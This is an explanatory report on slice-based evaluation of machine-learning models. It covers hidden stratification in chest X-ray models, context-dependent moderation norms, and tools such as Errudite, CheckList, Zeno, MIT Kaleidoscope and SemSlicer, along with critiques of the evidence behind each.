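# Evaluating machine-learning models with meaningful data slices and context-specific failure modes

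## Why average scores hide failures, and what a slice is

Developers usually judge a machine-learning model by an aggregate metric, a single score averaged over a whole test set. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of test examples on which the model's answer matches the correct one (the label). In slice-based evaluation, evaluators pick out particular kinds of input, often by what the input means, and measure how well the model does on each.

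Suppose a classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category, decides whether comments break a forum's rules. It is right on 95% of a test set of 10,000 comments, so it makes 500 errors. The set includes 200 comments that insult moderators, and the classifier is right on only 60% of those, which accounts for 80 of the errors. So 2% of the data produces 16% of the errors. The overall accuracy doesn't reveal this because 200 comments are too few to change it much. Without them, accuracy would be 95.7% (420 errors in 9,800). If the classifier got all 200 wrong, overall accuracy would still be 93.8%.

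If a group makes up a share *w* of the data, overall accuracy is *w* times the accuracy on the group plus (1 − *w*) times the accuracy on the rest. A group that makes up 2% of the data can therefore change overall accuracy by at most two percentage points.

### Slices, gaps and failure modes

A slice is a subset of the data whose members share a stated characteristic, and a slicing function is any procedure that decides whether an example belongs to it. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the slicing function as a rule that takes an input and its label and returns 1 for members and 0 for everything else. A line of code, a person reading comments, or a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions in ordinary words) can make this decision. A slice is programmatic if existing metadata or a simple rule can pick out its members, such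 as comments under twenty words. Insults to moderators form a semantic slice, which is defined by meaning, and no keyword list would catch them all.

The performance gap is the accuracy on all the data minus the accuracy on the slice:

$$\text{gap}(S) = \text{accuracy}(D) - \text{accuracy}(S)$$

In the forum example, the gap is 35 percentage points. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula and counts a model as underperforming on a group only when the gap exceeds a threshold that the evaluator chooses. Eyuboglu and colleagues instead compare the slice with the examples outside it. The two methods give similar gaps for a small slice (here, 35 points against the whole and 35.7 against the rest). But for a slice that is half the data, the gap against the whole is half the gap against the rest, so gaps from different studies may not be comparable.

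To be useful, a slice needs coherence as well as a large gap. Coherence is the degree to which the members of a slice share one concept a person can recognise. The classifier's 500 errors, taken together, have a gap of 95 points but lack coherence, because all they have in common is that the classifier got them wrong. Coherence also depends on who is looking at the slice. "Patients without chest drains" may mean little to the engineer who trained the model, but it means a good deal to a physician. Many methods for assembling coherent groups rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or image, and similar items have embeddings that lie close together. Two insults can therefore have similar embeddings even if they share no words.

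A slice is a set of inputs. A failure mode is a recurring kind of error that someone can describe in words, such as "leaves up insults phrased as compliments". *ProbeLLM* (2026) groups language models' failures by how the model went wrong as well as by what the input was about. A single mistake is not a failure mode. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) contrasts models with ordinary software, where one wrong output can be a bug worth fixing. People expect a statistical model to get some inputs wrong, so what matters is how often it does and on which inputs.

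This report also uses precision, recall and F1. For the forum classifier, precision is the share of flagged comments that really break the rules, and recall (doctors call it sensitivity) is the share of rule-breaking comments that the classifier flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are. A difference between two scores is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large. Chance matters most in small slices. For example, a classifier that errs on 5% of comments of every kind will make at least one error in about 23% of random groups of five, and its accuracy on those groups will be 80% or lower. But chance would very rarely produce eighty errors in 200 comments, where the average rate predicts ten.

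### The chest drains

The best-known real case comes from radiology. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. On pneumothorax it had an AUC of 0.87, in line with the published result it reproduced. (AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5.)

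A radiologist then reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. To check whether this was a pattern, a radiologist labelled each pneumothorax case in the test set as having a drain or not. The model's AUC was 0.94 on cases with a drain but 0.77 on cases without one, and its precision fell from 0.90 to 0.60. Because 80% of the pneumothorax cases had drains, the average mostly reflected the model's performance on those cases.

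The model had apparently learned to look for the chest drain used to treat a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), so it did best on patients whose doctors already knew about the condition. This is worse than an ordinary weakness because the model did less well on untreated patients, who needed it most and can die without treatment.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem "hidden stratification", meaning that a labelled class contains unrecognised subsets on which a model may behave quite differently. Labels are usually coarser than what they describe. For example, "lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid tumours, central and peripheral ones. In a second dataset, a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 had a sensitivity of 0.981 overall but 0.900 on subtle fractures. The team found such effects where a subset was rare, its labels were unreliable, its visual signs were faint, or,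 as with the drains, an irrelevant feature accompanied the diagnosis. The term is still in use, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that clinically important failures often do not match the metadata available to developers, which is a large part of why they stay hidden.

The shortcut found in the 2019 model also appears in newer ones. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models that learn from X-rays paired with text. Five scored higher on images with drains than on images without them, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The exception, CXR-CLIP, did no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax on another dataset, so its score had little room to fall when drains were absent.

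*Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that models use the tube as a shortcut, and that the gap does not arise simply because untreated collapses are smaller and harder to see. The study compared eight large pre-trained image models on only the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces, with and without a tube. With just a simple classifier trained on top of each model, the best sensitivity on images with a tube was 0.967, and no model beat guessing on images without one. Retraining the whole model helped (one reached 0.720 without a tube) but did not close the gap. The models also outlined the collapsed region, a task in which a tube is no help. The best performer's overlap with the true outline, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.308 without a tube and 0.248 with one, so the images with tubes were not easier to read.

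The one recent result that seems to contradict this is weaker evidence than it appears. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without for a model called MedCLIP. But its test set also divides the images without pneumothorax by drain, so every image in the with-drain comparison has a drain, and a model gains nothing there by relying on drains. The drain labels for the images without pneumothorax came from another model, and of five images that Pedersen and colleagues checked by eye, three marked "no drain" had one. They still interpret MedCLIP's internal confidence patterns as signs of the shortcut.

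### The same output in a different place

Everyone agrees on the right answer in the X-ray case, but people often disagree in other cases. A model's context is the community, organisation, place or task in which people use it, with its own norms and consequences of error. *Kaleidoscope* (Suresh, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the evaluation tool MIT Kaleidoscope, takes its examples from Reddit, where each forum (a "subreddit") has its own rules. Some forums ban talk of guns or diet advice, and a phrase that looks offensive to an outsider may be an inside joke.

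Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, trained a separate classifier on the past removals of each of 97 subreddits, then scored how strongly the same phrases predicted removal in each. "Tesla" scored 0.36 in the politics subreddit and 0.84 in the games subreddit. "Russian" scored 0.96 in politics, where users were accusing each other of being Russian spies, and 0.69 in history. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, and the score of an isolated phrase only roughly approximates a moderator's judgement, but these limitations probably don't account for differences this large.

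A forum's written rules also don't fully explain what it removes. ChatGPT had an F1 of 0.70 when Kim and colleagues gave it the forum's name and 0.68 when they added the official rules. A much smaller model trained on each forum's own removals scored 0.81. A newer language model would probably score higher than ChatGPT did, but it would still have to infer the unwritten norms.

Sometimes the written rules themselves conflict. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for moderation models, includes four rule sets, each of which forbids only what it lists. A gender-based insult breaks the rules for esports chat but not those for comments on a news livestream, while hatred based on nationality breaks the livestream rules but not the esports ones.

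A classifier's accuracy on a slice depends on the forum's labels as well as on the classifier. In the worked example, if a second forum labelled all 200 comments in the slice the opposite way, the same outputs would be right on 40% of them instead of 60%.

Some errors also do more harm than others. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a vision system that overlooks a pedestrian. The mistake is much more serious if the pedestrian is crossing the road than if they are on the pavement, but accuracy counts one error either way. Accuracy and F1 also don't show the direction of a mistake. A classifier that mostly errs by leaving up abusive comments can get the same score as one that mostly errs by taking down harmless ones.

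### What standard evaluation assumes

Hutchinson and colleagues came to these examples through a survey of 200 language and vision papers from leading conferences between 2017 and 2021. Of these papers, 195 evaluated a machine-learning model. Only 31 reported whether differences were statistically significant, and 26 gave error bars. Few broke down results by group.

They trace these habits to six assumptions that turn a hard question, how a model will behave in the setting where people use it, into an easy one, how often it is right on test data:

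- Only the consequences of the model's outputs matter, and not, for instance, how its makers obtained the data.
- The setting reduces to inputs and correct answers.
- Once the model has answered, the evaluator can forget the input and compare only the answer with the label.
- Every effect on every person fits on one numerical scale, so that averaging makes sense.
- All failures count alike.
- The test data resemble what the model will meet in use.

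Few evaluators would defend all six assumptions, but Hutchinson and colleagues argue that even sophisticated evaluations keep most of them. A robustness study, for example, may drop the last and keep the other five. Slicing mainly challenges the third, because evaluators return to the inputs to see what kinds the model got wrong. It does not by itself remove the fifth. Within the slice of moderator insults, a mild gibe and a death threat still count as one error each, unless someone slices again or weights the errors by harm.

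The survey covers papers from before the current generation of language models, but statistical practice does not seem to have improved much since. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024. They found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, about the same share as in the earlier survey (31 of 195 papers). They also found that 81% relied at least partly on exact matching, which gives every wrong answer the same score of zero.

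### Forming a hypothesis and checking it

The work on chest drains had two steps. A radiologist looked at errors and had an idea, and then came the labelling and counting. The idea was a failure hypothesis, an untested statement in words that a model does worse on a described group. Yang and colleagues divide quality assurance for models in the same way, into hypothesising and validating. In their running example, a developer sees a toxicity classifier flag a few harmless comments that mention Muslims, and suspects that it misjudges text about Muslims in general. A few errors can't show that, so the developer has to find many more comments about Muslims, including those the classifier handled correctly, and check whether its error rate on them is higher.

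Hypotheses about where a model fails can come from many sources, including reading through its errors, deliberately attacking it, a community's own norms, or a slice discovery method (an algorithm that searches for slices with many errors without being told what to look for). Each hypothesis needs careful checking, because acting on a false one can be expensive. Johnson and colleagues imagine a company that believes its self-driving system misses stop signs in snow. The company might collect more data in snowy regions or delay the launch there. If the system reads signs in snow as well as anywhere else, that effort is wasted, and retraining on the new data could even make the model worse on other groups.

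The best check of an idea uses data that played no part in suggesting it. The 2019 drain study was only a partial check, because its labelled test set probably included the errors the radiologist had noticed. The later studies on other models and datasets are stronger evidence.

A hypothesis can also pass the check and still mislead. Earlier work had found that pneumothorax models perform differently on men and women, and *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reproduces the difference (p < 0.001). But chest drains were not equally common in the two sexes. The difference was no longer significant in data balanced for drains, so the drains accounted for much of it.

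## Defining a slice by rules or by examples

In the chest-drain study, a radiologist looked at the X-rays one by one to decide which belonged to the slice. Few developers can do that for 100,000 comments, so they need a slicing function that software can run. They can write a rule, or start from a few examples and have software look for more like them.

### Queries

In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) wanted to improve on the usual way of studying a language model's errors, which was to read a sample and sort it by hand. They reviewed ten papers that used this method. The samples ranged from 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the model's total, and left out its correct answers.

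Their tool, Errudite, replaces sorting by hand with queries in a small formal language. They tried it on BiDAF, a 2016 model that answers questions about a Wikipedia passage by picking out a few of its words. In a query, `q` stands for the question, `g` for the correct answer and `p(m)` for the answer of model `m`. Functions compute properties of these, so `length(q) > 20` selects questions of more than twenty words, which is more exact than "long questions". `ENT(g) == ENT(p(m))` selects cases where the model's answer is the same type of thing as the correct one, such as a person or a date.

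Four of the ten people who tried Errudite suspected a failure mode in which BiDAF finds the right type of answer but the wrong instance of it. On a question about who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, for instance, it picked the man who arranged the 1996 version. A query for such errors finds 192 of them, or 5.7% of all BiDAF's errors, which seems to support the idea. But the picture changes when the query adds its conditions one at a time and counts correct answers too:

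| Questions selected | Answers exactly right |
|---|---|
| All questions | 68% |
| The correct answer is a named entity, such as a person or date | 80% |
| The passage also contains other entities of that type | 79% |
| The model's answer is also of that type | 88% |

Accuracy hardly falls, from 80% to 79%, when the passage contains rival answers. Wu and colleagues also count the 88% against the hypothesis, but that figure was bound to be higher. The last condition keeps only answers of the right type, and because a correct answer always has the right type, it removes only errors. Comparing 80% with 79% is fairer but still imperfect. The group with rivals is part of the larger group, so if most passages contain rivals, the two figures would be close whatever the rivals' effect.

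Errudite can also edit inputs. Wu and colleagues replaced the wrong answer in each of the 192 passages with a "#" and ran BiDAF again. It got 91 questions right. For 56 it gave a different wrong answer, almost always another entity of the same type, and for 45 it returned the same part of the passage, including the "#". So rival answers do cause many of these errors, even though BiDAF usually answers correctly when they are present.

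The ten participants also wrote queries to reproduce "imprecise answer boundaries", a category that researchers had sorted by hand in an earlier analysis. They were confident that they had captured it (4.8 out of 5 on average), but their queries covered from 13.8% to 45.2% of BiDAF's errors. One participant allowed the predicted answer to be off by up to two words at either end, while another required an F1 above 0.7 between the words of the predicted and correct answers. Sorting errors by hand under the same heading might have hidden this disagreement.

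### Templates

A query can only find examples already in the dataset. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which generates new ones from templates. A user writes a sentence with blanks, such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", and a list of words for each blank. The software then produces every combination, including "I didn't love the food". Ten entries in each list would give 1,000 sentences. The template makes every sentence negative, so nobody has to label them. If the user needs more words, a language model can suggest some. For "I really ___ the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret", which the user sorts into positive and negative.

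Examples generated from templates aren't strictly a slice, because nobody collected them. But templates can cover semantic categories that queries can't select. Yang and colleagues judged that 32 of 41 CheckList tests cover behaviour for which a simple rule could hardly find examples in existing data, such as whether a model gives the author's own opinion more weight than other people's.

CheckList has three types of test. A minimum functionality test has a fixed right answer, as in the example above. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the city in a tweet about an airline, and counts a failure if the prediction changes. A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect, such as adding "You are lame" to a tweet, which should not make a model score it as more positive. Invariance and directional tests compare a model's outputs before and after the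 change, so they don't need correct labels.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that rate text as positive or negative. Google's failed on 54.2% of sentences such as "The food is not poor". All three failed on at least 90% of sentences with the negation at the end, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". The tests used the 2019 versions of these services, so the rates are out of date.

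Results on templates can still differ greatly from results on natural text. The team also tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained on film reviews. On real review sentences containing a negation, BERT was right 91.5% of the time and RoBERTa 93.9%. On templates that put neutral words between the negation and the opinion ("I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great"), they failed 74.0% and 30.2% of the time, respectively. A slice of all sentences with a negation would have hidden this weakness among easier cases. But the template results don't measure how often people write such sentences, so a 74% failure rate on a template doesn't predict the error rate in use.

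In one experiment, 18 people with some experience of language models spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. The six who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 bugs that they rated worth fixing. Another six had a list of language skills to test, such as handling negation or the order of events, and found an average of 5.5. The last six had both the list and the template tools, and found an average of 6.2. Templates raised the number of examples per test from 5 to 198, but most of the gain in bugs found came from the list. With only six people in each group, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 could easily be chance.

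The method also helped experts. A Microsoft team spent about five hours using CheckList on its own service, which it had already tested extensively, and found many previously unknown bugs.

### Filters, and what practitioners build with them

CheckList is for text, but many developers work with images, sound or sensor readings. Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Zeno*, interviewed 18 practitioners about how they evaluate models before building a tool for any type of data. All 18 worked to improve aggregate metrics, and all also checked their models on realistic uses. Eleven made up their own inputs to look for failures. Ten built test sets to measure how common a suspected failure was, but none of the ten used a standard framework, mainly because existing tools didn't fit their data or models. The other eight all wanted to test in more detail than they did. (The team recruited through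 social media, contacts and referrals, so the counts may not be typical of the field.)

The interviews also show why a general score was not enough. A speech-training company whose product depended on filler words had to change its transcription supplier because Google's service stopped registering "um" after an update. At another company, managers often made decisions on F1 alone, although different clients needed different balances of precision and recall. Twelve of the 18 interviewees worked in teams where customer-service staff passed on users' complaints, but most reports described a single case or were very general, so engineers struggled to reproduce the failures.

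The tool Zeno shows a dataset alongside a chart for each column of metadata. A user selects part of a chart, such as recordings made five metres from the microphone, and Zeno computes the model's score on the matching examples. The user can combine several filters and save the result as a slice. If the column a user needs doesn't exist, a programmer can write a function that computes it, such as one that measures how loud each recording is.

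*Zeno* describes four case studies. In one, a researcher examined a breast-cancer model that was 80% accurate on 6,635 images with very little metadata. On the advice of medical-imaging researchers, he or she used a software library to compute dozens of image features, then filtered the images by those features and found that the model did much worse on dense tissue, which human radiologists also find difficult. In another, a researcher with no programming background searched an image generator's prompts for "scientist", and every matching picture showed a man. Each case study involved one practitioner in a one-hour session, after the developers had helped with the set-up. The studies show that people can find real problems with Zeno, but not that they find more than they would with other tools.

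zeno-ml, the project's account on the code-sharing site GitHub, retired the original code in October 2023 in favour of ZenoHub, a website for sharing evaluations and slices. This gave Yang and colleagues a way to see which slices people build. In the 20 most popular text projects, they found 17 slicing criteria with 282 uses between them. Existing labels, such as the subject or language of a text, accounted for 124 uses, simple calculations such as text length for 109, and pattern matching for 46. The remaining 3 sorted texts by topic with a machine-learning model. So 279 of the 282 were programmatic slices.

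The count shows what people built with a tool that makes programmatic slices easy. Yang and colleagues think people may have wanted other kinds of slices, and point to hypotheses that researchers formed without such a tool. An earlier study of models that judge whether one sentence follows from another had proposed eight kinds of error. Half of them, including errors on sentence pairs that require real-world knowledge, would be hard to capture with a rule. Metadata can also carry meaning, but an evaluator can slice by a category such as "philosophy" only if someone has already labelled the texts.

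### How much a pattern misses

Yang and colleagues measured the problem on 196 short texts about hotels, which other researchers had written to test models that rate text as positive or negative. About 33 of the texts concern a hotel's location, but a search for the word "location" found only about two of them, a recall of 0.059. Reviewers can describe a hotel's location without using the word, for example by saying that they liked being five minutes from the beach.

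The team then read 30% of the slice closely and wrote a pattern that matches "location", "walk", "far from", "close to", "neighborhood" or "near". Recall rose to 0.65, so the pattern still missed about a third of the slice. Recall on new reviews would probably be lower, because the texts used to score the pattern included the ones the team had read to write it. Yang and colleagues don't give the pattern's precision, but it would also match irrelevant terms such as "nearly" and "walk-in shower".

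This is a single slice, and they used it to explain why they did not compare keyword rules with their own tool, SemSlicer. SemSlicer uses a language model to decide what belongs in a slice. Rules should do better on concepts with a standard vocabulary, but the example shows that a rule can take a lot of work and still miss much of a slice that any reader would recognise.

Leaving out members of a slice can also distort the result. If a classifier handles comments with the obvious keywords well and the rest badly, a slice defined by those keywords will make the performance gap look smaller than it is.

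### Growing a slice from examples

People can often recognise members of a slice more easily than they can write a rule for them. MIT Kaleidoscope, the 2023 tool from Suresh and colleagues, makes use of this. It builds a slice in rounds:

1. The user picks a few seed examples, usually by searching for a word.
2. The software averages the seeds' embeddings.
3. It retrieves the examples whose embeddings lie closest to that average.
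4. It groups the retrieved examples into clusters and shows the main words in each.
5. The user adds whole clusters or single examples to the slice and ignores the rest.
6. The additions join the seeds, and the software returns to step 2.

If *e*(*x*) is the embedding of comment *x*, and the user has chosen *n* comments so far, the average μ and the distance *d* from it are:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(x_i), \qquad d(x) = \lVert e(x) - \mu \rVert$$

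The distance is straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose two seeds lie at (1, 4) and (3, 4), so their average is (2, 4). A comment at (2, 5) is 1 unit away and one at (6, 1) is 5 units away, so the software shows the first comment sooner. It forms the clusters with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups so that each point is closer to its own group's average than to any other group's.

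Suresh and colleagues demonstrate the method by building a slice called "insulting mods" (moderators) from the Reddit forum r/news. Their data for each forum has 15,000 comments, 5,000 of which moderators had removed. A search for "mods" returns three clusters: long discussions of moderators, anti-Islamic insults aimed at them, and short hostile remarks. The user takes seeds from the second and third clusters. The software then retrieves related comments, including complaints about censorship that a keyword search would have missed because they never use the word "mods". After four or five rounds, the slice has 187 comments.

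A publicly available moderation model flagged 64 of these 187 comments (34.2%). If all 187 should be removed, the model catches about a third of the insults. But the user made that judgement, and the test doesn't check it against the forum's record of which comments its moderators removed. The user can also add a cluster after only skimming it, so some of the 187 may not be insults.

The user also has to decide when to stop. In the r/news example, new results began to repeat what was already in the slice. Suresh and colleagues call this convergence and treat it as a sign that the slice covers the concept. In divergence, the results drift away from the concept, usually because the data contains few examples of it. For instance, a user who tried to collect positive discussions of LGBT people from r/funny kept getting negative comments, which were much more common there.

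Convergence is only a rough sign, as Suresh and colleagues acknowledge. The search looks near one average, so it can stop finding new comments there while other members of the slice lie far away. Averaging can also fail when the seeds are two very different kinds of comment. The average of points at (0, 0) and (10, 0) is (5, 0), and the comments nearest to it may resemble neither seed. Users can work around both problems by searching for another word and starting again from different seeds.

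### Three versions of "political comments"

The forum r/funny bans political comments. Suresh and colleagues used this rule to compare MIT Kaleidoscope with CheckList and Errudite. They built a test set with each tool and measured how often a moderation model failed to flag the comments in it.

| Tool | How the team built the set | Size | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckList | Two sets of templates with political figures, groups and issues | 30,600 and 8,800 sentences | 99% and 86% |
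| Errudite | A search for the names of political figures | 124 comments | 80% |
| MIT Kaleidoscope | Seeds from a search for "Trump", then retrieval | 272 comments | 66% |

All four tests suggest that the model would miss most political comments. This isn't surprising, because the models in the study learned from ratings of how toxic or offensive a comment was, and a political comment may be neither. But the failure rate ranges from 66% to 99% depending on how the team defined the slice. Even the difference between 66% and 80% is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is about three times the typical sampling error for sets of this size.

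Suresh and colleagues suggest that the model flags more of the real political comments in r/funny because they tend to be more aggressive than template sentences. This is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it, because they built all the sets themselves, including the one for their own tool, and nobody had labelled every political comment in the forum to provide a true rate for comparison.

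Some of their choices may also have lowered the 66%. While building the slice, they moved some related comments into separate sets, including one for detailed discussions of political issues. These are probably more polite than the rest, so a toxicity model is less likely to flag them. Their data also contained far more removed comments than a random sample of the forum probably would, and removed comments are more likely to be insulting. The Errudite figure may be too high because its search included harmless comments that mention a politician, such as one about Donald Trump's cameo in a film, and the model may have been right not to flag them.

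In a fairer comparison, people would label a random sample of the forum's comments as political or not, and users with no stake in the result would build the slices. Researchers could then measure each slice's precision and recall, and see which slice's failure rate was closest to the true one.

One clear advantage of rules is that anyone can read an Errudite query, see what it includes and run it on next month's comments. A slice from MIT Kaleidoscope is just a list of comments, so testing the model on new data means repeating the rounds.

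### Labelling the doubtful cases

A classifier trained on a user's yes-or-no answers provides a slicing function that also works on new data, but it is difficult to keep the number of answers small. MIT Kaleidoscope shows the user the comments closest to the average, many of which obviously belong, and its search does not use the ones the user ignores. In active learning, the software instead chooses the questions whose answers should improve the classifier most. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) applies active learning to slices.

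They illustrate the idea with GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, which wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London. The model may associate cold places with the north. The software could then propose a similar mistake, such as GPT-5's answer that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south, and a person would check whether it belongs to the same slice.

Formally, each example has an input *x*, a correct label *y* and a list *s* of zeros and ones that records which of *k* slices it belongs to. The software starts with a trained model, a small set of examples for which it knows *s*, a larger set for which it knows only *x* and *y*, and a budget of *K* questions. A query strategy chooses which example to ask about next. The output is a slicing function φ that predicts *s* from *x* and *y*. Its accuracy on slice *j* is how often it gives the right answer:

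$$\text{accuracy}_j = P\big(\phi_j(x, y) = s_j\big)$$

The simplest strategy is to ask about the example the software is least sure of. If *p*(*x*) is the estimated probability that *x* belongs to the slice, this is the example with *p*(*x*) closest to one half. Zhang and colleagues tested this strategy and two other measures of uncertainty, though for a single yes-or-no slice all three rank examples in the same order. They also tested choosing examples that were as varied as possible and choosing examples at random. Asking about uncertain examples gave higher accuracy with fewer labels.

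The experiments used online comments from a toxicity dataset, with its existing labels in place of a person's answers. For a slice called "disagree", a small neural network using a language model's embeddings reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 labels (2%). Three other set-ups reached 81.0% to 83.0% with 1,000 to 3,500 labels.

The saving is less certain than it looks because Zhang and colleagues report the highest accuracy each set-up reached on the test data. A user without labelled test data wouldn't know to stop at 250. The best result also needed careful tuning.

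A bigger problem is that the share of comments belonging to "disagree" is not reported. If it were 15%, a classifier that always answered "no" would be 85% accurate without finding any members. Recall and precision would show whether the classifier with 85.8% accuracy is better than this baseline. The experiments also tested only whether the software could find members of a known group, not whether a toxicity classifier makes more errors on that group.

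Identity slices, such as "female" and "christian", were much easier to learn than "disagree". With one simple type of classifier, a few hundred labels were enough for high accuracy on the identity slices, but accuracy on "disagree" and "sad" barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, since comments about Christians tend to share words, unlike comments that readers disagree with.

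Where the labels come from probably matters too. Hugging Face's *jigsaw unintended bias* page, which appears to describe the same data, lists "disagree", "sad" and "likes" with metadata such as the comment's date, separately from the identity labels. Zhang and colleagues call slices defined by these labels "reaction based". If the label records how readers responded, a comment about taxes and one about football can both belong to "disagree" without sharing any wording or subject. The same comment might also belong to the slice when posted under one article but not under another with different readers, and a classifier that sees only the text could not tell the two cases apart.

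## Defining a slice by a description in plain language

Rules miss slice members whose wording nobody anticipated, and a classifier trained on a user's yes-or-no answers may need hundreds of them. A language model can give these answers itself from a short description of the slice, and in this role it is called a labelling model.

To use SemSlicer, a tool from Yang and colleagues, the user supplies a dataset and a criterion, which can be a single word. SemSlicer turns the criterion into a prompt for a language model and runs that prompt on every record.

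### From one word to a slice

Consider again the developer who suspects that a toxicity classifier misjudges comments about Muslims. With the criterion "Muslim", SemSlicer can take these steps, some of them optional:

1. It writes a question. A template gives "Is the text related to Muslim?", or a language model can write the question from a longer description.
2. It refines the question. A language model suggests improvements and rewrites it, and a person can edit the result.
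3. It picks eight comments to serve as examples. Only about 1% of the comments in one test dataset concern Muslims, so eight random ones would usually include none. To get more variety, SemSlicer can group the comments by their embeddings and take one from each group.
4. A stronger language model labels these examples. A comment about hardline Muslims gets a "yes", and one about the pagan origins of Christmas gets a "no".
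5. If nearly all the examples have the same label, a language model writes extra ones with the other label.
6. The labelling model receives the question, the examples and one new comment, and answers "yes" or "no". SemSlicer repeats this for every comment, and those with a "yes" form the slice.

Using two models saves money. In the tests, GPT-4 Turbo labelled the few examples, and Flan-T5-XXL, a much smaller model that anyone can download, labelled the thousands of other records. Both models predate 2025, and current ones would probably label more accurately.

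Even with a better model, which comments end up in a slice would depend on the question the model is asked. One comment that SemSlicer put in the "Muslim" slice complains about Turkey under its ruling party. The comment is arguably "related to" Muslims, but a developer who wants to know how the classifier treats comments about Muslims as people might leave it out.

### Accuracy and cost on 26 slices

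Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on four datasets that already had labels for 26 slices:

- HateCheck has 3,728 texts that researchers wrote to test hate-speech detectors, with slices for seven groups of people.
- AdaTest is the set of 196 hotel texts, with slices for six topics such as price.
- The Amazon data has 6,000 product reviews, with slices for five product categories.
- CivilComments has 6,000 online comments, with slices for eight groups of people. Crowdworkers had recorded which groups each comment refers to.

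They compared nine ways of building the prompt, including these seven:

| How SemSlicer built the prompt | Average F1 | Cost per slice |
|---|---|---|
| Template question | 0.630 | $0.26 |
| Template question, rewritten by GPT-4 | 0.582 | $0.26 |
| Question written by GPT-4 | 0.626 | $0.26 |
| Template question, random examples labelled by Flan-T5 | 0.699 | $1.68 |
| Template question, varied examples labelled by GPT-4 | 0.716 | $1.69 |
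| Question edited by a person | 0.719 | $8.13 |
| Question edited by a person, varied examples labelled by GPT-4 | 0.759 | $9.56 |

Human editing raised the average F1 by 0.089 without examples and by 0.043 with them. One of the researchers did the editing, so other users might gain less. The costs are 2024 estimates for a slice of the 6,000 comments from CivilComments. Yang and colleagues estimate that crowdworkers would charge $432 for the same job, about 45 times the cost of the most expensive set-up.

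Automatic rewriting was erratic. For the "immigrant" slice in HateCheck, the template question had an F1 of 0.800. GPT-4's rewrite of that question lowered F1 to 0.219, but a question it wrote from scratch raised F1 to 0.945. A user would have to read the final question, or look at some of the comments it selects, to know whether GPT-4 had made the question better or worse.

Scores also differed widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. The best set-up scored 0.886 on HateCheck and 0.592 on CivilComments. On the "Muslim" slice, the template question alone scored 0.977 in HateCheck, probably because the texts there usually name the group they are about, but 0.609 in CivilComments. Adding examples labelled by GPT-4 raised the CivilComments score to 0.731, and human editing raised it to 0.820.

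Some of SemSlicer's apparent errors on CivilComments may be errors in the original labels. Yang and colleagues reviewed 40 comments that SemSlicer had included but the crowdworkers had not, drawn from four slices with low precision ("male", "female", "homosexual" and "christian"). They judged that 24 of them did belong in the slices. Some of these comments refer to the group indirectly, for example by mentioning "Pride" or "scripture".

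If the same proportion held throughout a slice with a precision of 0.30, its true precision would be 0.72. But the researchers were judging their own tool and don't report hiding its answers from themselves. The crowdworkers had also recorded which groups a comment refers to, while SemSlicer checked what it is related to, so a comment about scripture can reasonably get a "no" from the crowdworkers and a "yes" from SemSlicer.

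### How labelling errors change the measured gap

Evaluators want to know how well the tested model does on the slice, and they can often find out from an imperfect one. Suppose the slice has precision *p*, so that a share *p* of the selected records really belong. If labelling errors are independent of the tested model's errors, the selected members are as hard for the model as the missed ones, and the records included by mistake are as easy as other non-members. Then:

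$$\text{measured accuracy} = p \times \text{accuracy inside} + (1 - p) \times \text{accuracy outside}$$

With 70% accuracy inside the slice, 93% outside it and *p* = 0.5, the measured accuracy is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 93% = 81.5%. If the slice is small, overall accuracy is also close to 93%, so a true gap of about 23 percentage points looks like one of about 11.5. Recall doesn't appear in the formula. Missing members at random makes the measured accuracy noisier, because there are fewer records to test, but doesn't bias it.

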